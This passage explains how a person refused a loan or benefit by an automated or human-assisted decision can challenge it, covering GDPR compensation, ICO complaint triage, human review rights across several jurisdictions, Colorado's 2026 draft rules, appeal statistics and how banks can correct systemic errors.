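The applicant can claim compensation for financial loss and for distress. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR alone does not justify compensation, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Suppose the applicant borrowed €5,000 elsewhere for three years at 12% interest instead of this bank's 7%, which cost them about €420 more. To recover this, they would have to show that a breach caused the loss. The bank can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused it. If the lender that reported the payment did so wrongly, a claim against that lender may be better. For a loss this small,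 a free complaint to a financial ombudsman may be more practical than a lawsuit.

Since 19 June 2026, organisations in Britain have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days, and to investigate and respond without undue delay, according to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*. Anyone dissatisfied with the result can then go to the regulator, the ICO.

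### How the ICO handles complaints

The ICO investigates only some of the complaints it receives. *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints* (Boguslawski and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that case officers can archive lower-risk cases and concentrate on those that involve many people, children, serious harm or wider compliance problems. The law firm Mills & Reeve adds that officers also consider whether an investigation is in the public interest and whether the ICO already knows about the issue. They may record the other complaints without investigating them.

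One wrongly recorded payment affects one person, so the loan applicant's complaint could easily end up in the "recorded only" group.

Campaigners object to this. Duncan McCann of the Good Law Project, a British campaign group, says the regulator will throw complaints into a "digital bin" unless someone faces serious and continuing harm (Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints*). The group's lawyers, acting for Jim Killock, who runs the Open Rights Group, wrote to the ICO threatening to challenge the framework in court (Good Law Project's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026)). Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* says that the ICO took "regulatory action" in one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024. That figure does not show how many organisations put something right after the ICO contacted them informally.

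The ICO answers that it still assesses and records every complaint, and uses the records to spot trends and organisations that attract repeated complaints. In a consultation document, the ICO (2025) admitted that under its previous system it generally took cases in chronological order and had no dedicated triage team, so serious complaints could wait. It also says it lacks the money to meet "unprecedented" demand, according to Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026).

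Triage is reasonable for a regulator that cannot investigate everything. But the applicant still needs someone to decide whether the bank was wrong, which a trend report does not do. The courts offer limited help. In *Delo* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the ICO does not have to reach a conclusion on the merits of every complaint.

The ICO also plans to act when complaints about one organisation reach a threshold. In *The proposed threshold approach*, the ICO says it will introduce, later in 2026, its processes for using this information. A threshold could alert the ICO to a bank with a faulty data feed, but only if enough customers notice the fault and complain.

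### When a person took the decision

If an officer really assessed the file before the refusal, Articles 22(3) and 22C do not apply. The applicant can still see their data, have errors corrected, complain to the regulator and claim compensation. Equality law applies whether a person or an AI system made the decision. For many loans in the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive also gives a right to human review. A British applicant has no equivalent right under Article 22C and relies on the complaints process and rules specific to lending.

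Public bodies in Britain must also take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need to decide properly. This duty is called the *Tameside* principle, after a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over the reorganisation of its schools. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the principle to councils that use AI. A council that cannot explain where its key inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable they are, may struggle to defend its decision.

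Suppose a council officer ends someone's housing support because a system has flagged undeclared income. The claimant says the money was a one-off gift, but the officer never looks at the bank statement. The officer took part in the decision, so Article 22C does not help the claimant. The claimant can still ask a court for judicial review, on the ground that no reasonable officer would have decided without checking.

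The *Tameside* principle is a limited safeguard. Courts let the public body decide how much to investigate and intervene only if its choice was irrational. A successful claimant usually gets a new decision rather than the benefit itself. The principle does not bind a private bank.

The duty to gather information can extend beyond the individual file. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether people can challenge public bodies for failing to collect systematic information, either under *Tameside* or under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty because it had not checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential.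 A public body that buys a system without adequate instructions therefore takes a legal risk itself.

### Human review outside Europe

The right to review varies widely between legal systems:

| Place and rule | When it applies | Can the person have a human review the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, from 1 January 2027 | A system materially influenced a decision with an adverse outcome | Yes, as far as commercially reasonable |
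| California, privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | A covered business made a significant decision without human involvement | Yes, unless the business lets people opt out of automation instead; some hiring and admissions tools are exempt |
| Brazil, General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | A solely automated decision affected the person's interests, including their credit profile | The person can demand a review, but the article does not require a human to carry it out |
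| Quebec, private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | An organisation decided exclusively by automated means | The person can present their observations to an employee who is able to review the decision |
| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | A fully automated decision significantly affected rights or duties | The person can refuse the decision, which may lead to a human one, but not if it rests on consent, law or a contract |
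| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision had a major influence on the person's rights and interests | The person can refuse a decision made only by automated means, but the article sets out no review procedure |

Colorado's rule has the broadest trigger because it applies even if a human made the final decision. Adding a token reviewer therefore doesn't remove the right to appeal, whereas under the GDPR it can appear to. Colorado also has no size threshold and covers non-profits, while California's rules apply only to businesses above certain limits, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial privacy rules, so a loan applicant there may gain little.

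Brazil's legislature passed a requirement in 2019 that a human review appeals of automated decisions, but the president vetoed it. A Brazilian lender can therefore answer a request for review by running another automated check, which would find a corrected payment but probably not a hospital stay that explains a missed payment.

A South Korean loan applicant often cannot refuse an automated decision, because the lender can justify it as a step needed for a contract. The country's credit information law partly makes up for this by letting people submit favourable information, correct the data and ask for a new calculation.

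### Colorado's 2026 rulemaking

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new act requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office collected informal comments until 13 July and filed draft rules on 11 August. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

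The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), set out an unusually detailed appeal process. The organisation would have 30 days after the decision to explain it. After a request for review, it would have ten days to confirm receipt and 45 days to finish. Where possible, it would suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did, and they could not use an automated decision system to help with the review. The organisation would give reasons specific to the evidence, and record who reviewed the case, what they saw and why they decided as they did.

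Under the draft, a person's word would be enough to establish that data were inaccurate if the organisation got the data from someone else and had no documents to support them. In the loan case, the bank would have to produce evidence of the missed April payment or correct the entry.

The depth of the review would depend on what went wrong. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant loses a lease because the system had no record that investigators had cleared them of breaking the rental agreement. The reviewer must consider this new evidence. In another, a shop refuses a customer a credit card because their credit score is too low, and the reviewer only has to check that the system worked and applied the threshold. An applicant who simply asks for reconsideration may therefore get a technical check. They have a better claim to a full review if they know what information the system lacked, such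 as a hospital stay, and say so in the appeal.

Business groups want looser rules. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, argued that the rules should focus on the reviewer's competence and authority rather than separation from the original decision-maker. It also argued that the attorney general had no power to require organisations to suspend outcomes. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the October draft still demanded more than the act's standard of a trained reviewer with authority to override.

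Crenshaw also objected to the October draft's presumption that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the person and the result agreed with that output. The presumption would apply even to a careful officer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software. That is a fair point about cause and effect, but the organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, and it is the only party likely to have such evidence.

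Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the hearing that many of the rules would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility for harm. In *Making review rights usable*, a Contestability comment, graduate student Kerry Thornhill asks for reasons that people can investigate. An applicant told that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to check. If the reason given is that the record shows four months of experience and the job requires twelve, the applicant can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

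According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. That may make the first year easier for banks, but ordinary failures to review a case properly may then have few consequences.

### How many people appeal, and how many succeed

Hardly any organisation seems to publish how many people contest automated decisions under Article 22, so the best figures come from other settings. KFF, an American health policy organisation, has analysed refusals by health insurers. YouTube has published figures for Content ID, which automatically finds copyrighted material in uploaded videos.

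| Decision | Share challenged | Challenges that succeeded at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Private Medicare plans refusing to approve treatment in advance, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| Health plans sold on the US government's insurance marketplace refusing to pay claims, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% |
| YouTube copyright claims, first half of 2021 | About 0.5% | 60% |

Only the YouTube figures mainly concern automated decisions. Insurers vary in how much they use software, and KFF's data don't distinguish automated refusals from human ones.

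An appeal can succeed even when the original decision was right on the information available. For example, a doctor may have sent missing records with the appeal. On YouTube, a copyright owner who fails to answer a dispute in time loses the claim, whether or not it was valid. Reviewers also miss errors, so a failed appeal can leave a wrong decision in place.

The Medicare figures still show that appeals matter, because almost one in ten refusals (about 9.6%) changed after an appeal. That percentage is the share of refusals that were appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that changed the decision.

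### People who never appeal

People who appeal are more likely than those who do not to have good evidence, time, confidence and help. An 82% success rate therefore does not mean that about 82% of all refusals are wrong, and a 1% appeal rate does not mean that nearly everyone accepts the result.

The success rate of appeals gives little information, as an example with two hypothetical banks shows. Suppose each bank refuses 10,000 applicants, receives 200 appeals and grants 100 of them, and that the reviewers always decide correctly.

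| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 150 | 3,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 100 (67%) | 100 (3%) |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 100 (1%) | 100 (1.4%) |
| Success rate of appeals | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody corrects | 50 | 2,900 |

The two banks would publish identical appeal statistics, so someone has to check the refusals that were not appealed to tell the banks apart. If a bank reviews a random 400 of these and finds 32 wrong, the error rate among all its unappealed refusals is about 8%, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 11%. The reviewers should also phone the applicants, because the file will not show circumstances such as a hospital stay.

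Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, whether or not people had appealed. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff were involved in the rest, of which 44% were wrong.

Errors in credit records are also more common than the number of complaints would indicate. In a 2013 study, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their credit reports. About one in five got a correction after disputing an entry, and about one in twenty moved to a better risk category because of it. Most corrections therefore made little difference to how lenders would see the person, but a bank that has refused 10,000 applications could expect some of those refusals to rest on errors the applicants have never seen.

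A high success rate is not a good target for an appeals process either. Suppose Bank B simplifies its form, and appeals rise from 200 to 600 while successful appeals rise from 100 to 180. The success rate falls from 50% to 30%, but the bank corrects 80 more wrong refusals.

### What the bank should change afterwards

*Fully automated decision making AI systems*, a 2019 post for the ICO by Binns and Gallo, recommended recording every automated decision, any challenge to it and the result. An organisation should change the system if challenges regularly change decisions, and may have to suspend it if it finds grave or frequent mistakes. In its current draft, the ICO also wants organisations to monitor how often reviewers reverse decisions.

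The count alone doesn't tell the bank what to fix, so it should also record why each appeal succeeded.

| Why the appeal succeeded | Change to the system or process | Change to the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Another lender reported a payment wrongly | Check every refusal that used the same lender's data | Warn officers about this source until the lender fixes it |
| The system knew nothing about an illness | Ask all applicants about missed payments before refusing | Add examples of explanations and the evidence to request |
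| The score was too high for someone with short credit records | Ask the provider to test and adjust the model for this group | Update the group's error rates and the referral rule |
| An officer ignored the instruction sheet | Review the officer's workload and training | Rewrite the warning if several officers misunderstood it |

When the bank finds a fault that affects other people, it should reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal. If the other lender reported all its payments for 3 April 2025 as late, the applicant's bank statement is evidence about everyone whose payment to that lender was due that day. Reopening their cases is also one of the few ways an appeal can help people who do not know they have grounds for one.

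Some faults come from choices the provider made when building the system. Binns and Gallo give the example of a model that groups everyone aged 20 to 39 together, when narrower age bands would have produced quite different predictions. They also mention outliers, people whose circumstances were rare in the training data. The bank cannot correct either problem alone, so it should describe the pattern to the provider, without names or medical details. The provider can then test the model and give all its customers revised instructions.

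Binns and Gallo suggest adding corrected decisions to the training data. In credit scoring, this could lead the system to repeat officers' mistakes, because a reversed refusal shows that an officer changed their mind, not that the applicant will repay. Corrected facts, such as the April payment, are safe to use straight away. Before training on the approvals, the bank should wait to see whether the borrowers repay, and remember that their results cover only people who appealed and won.
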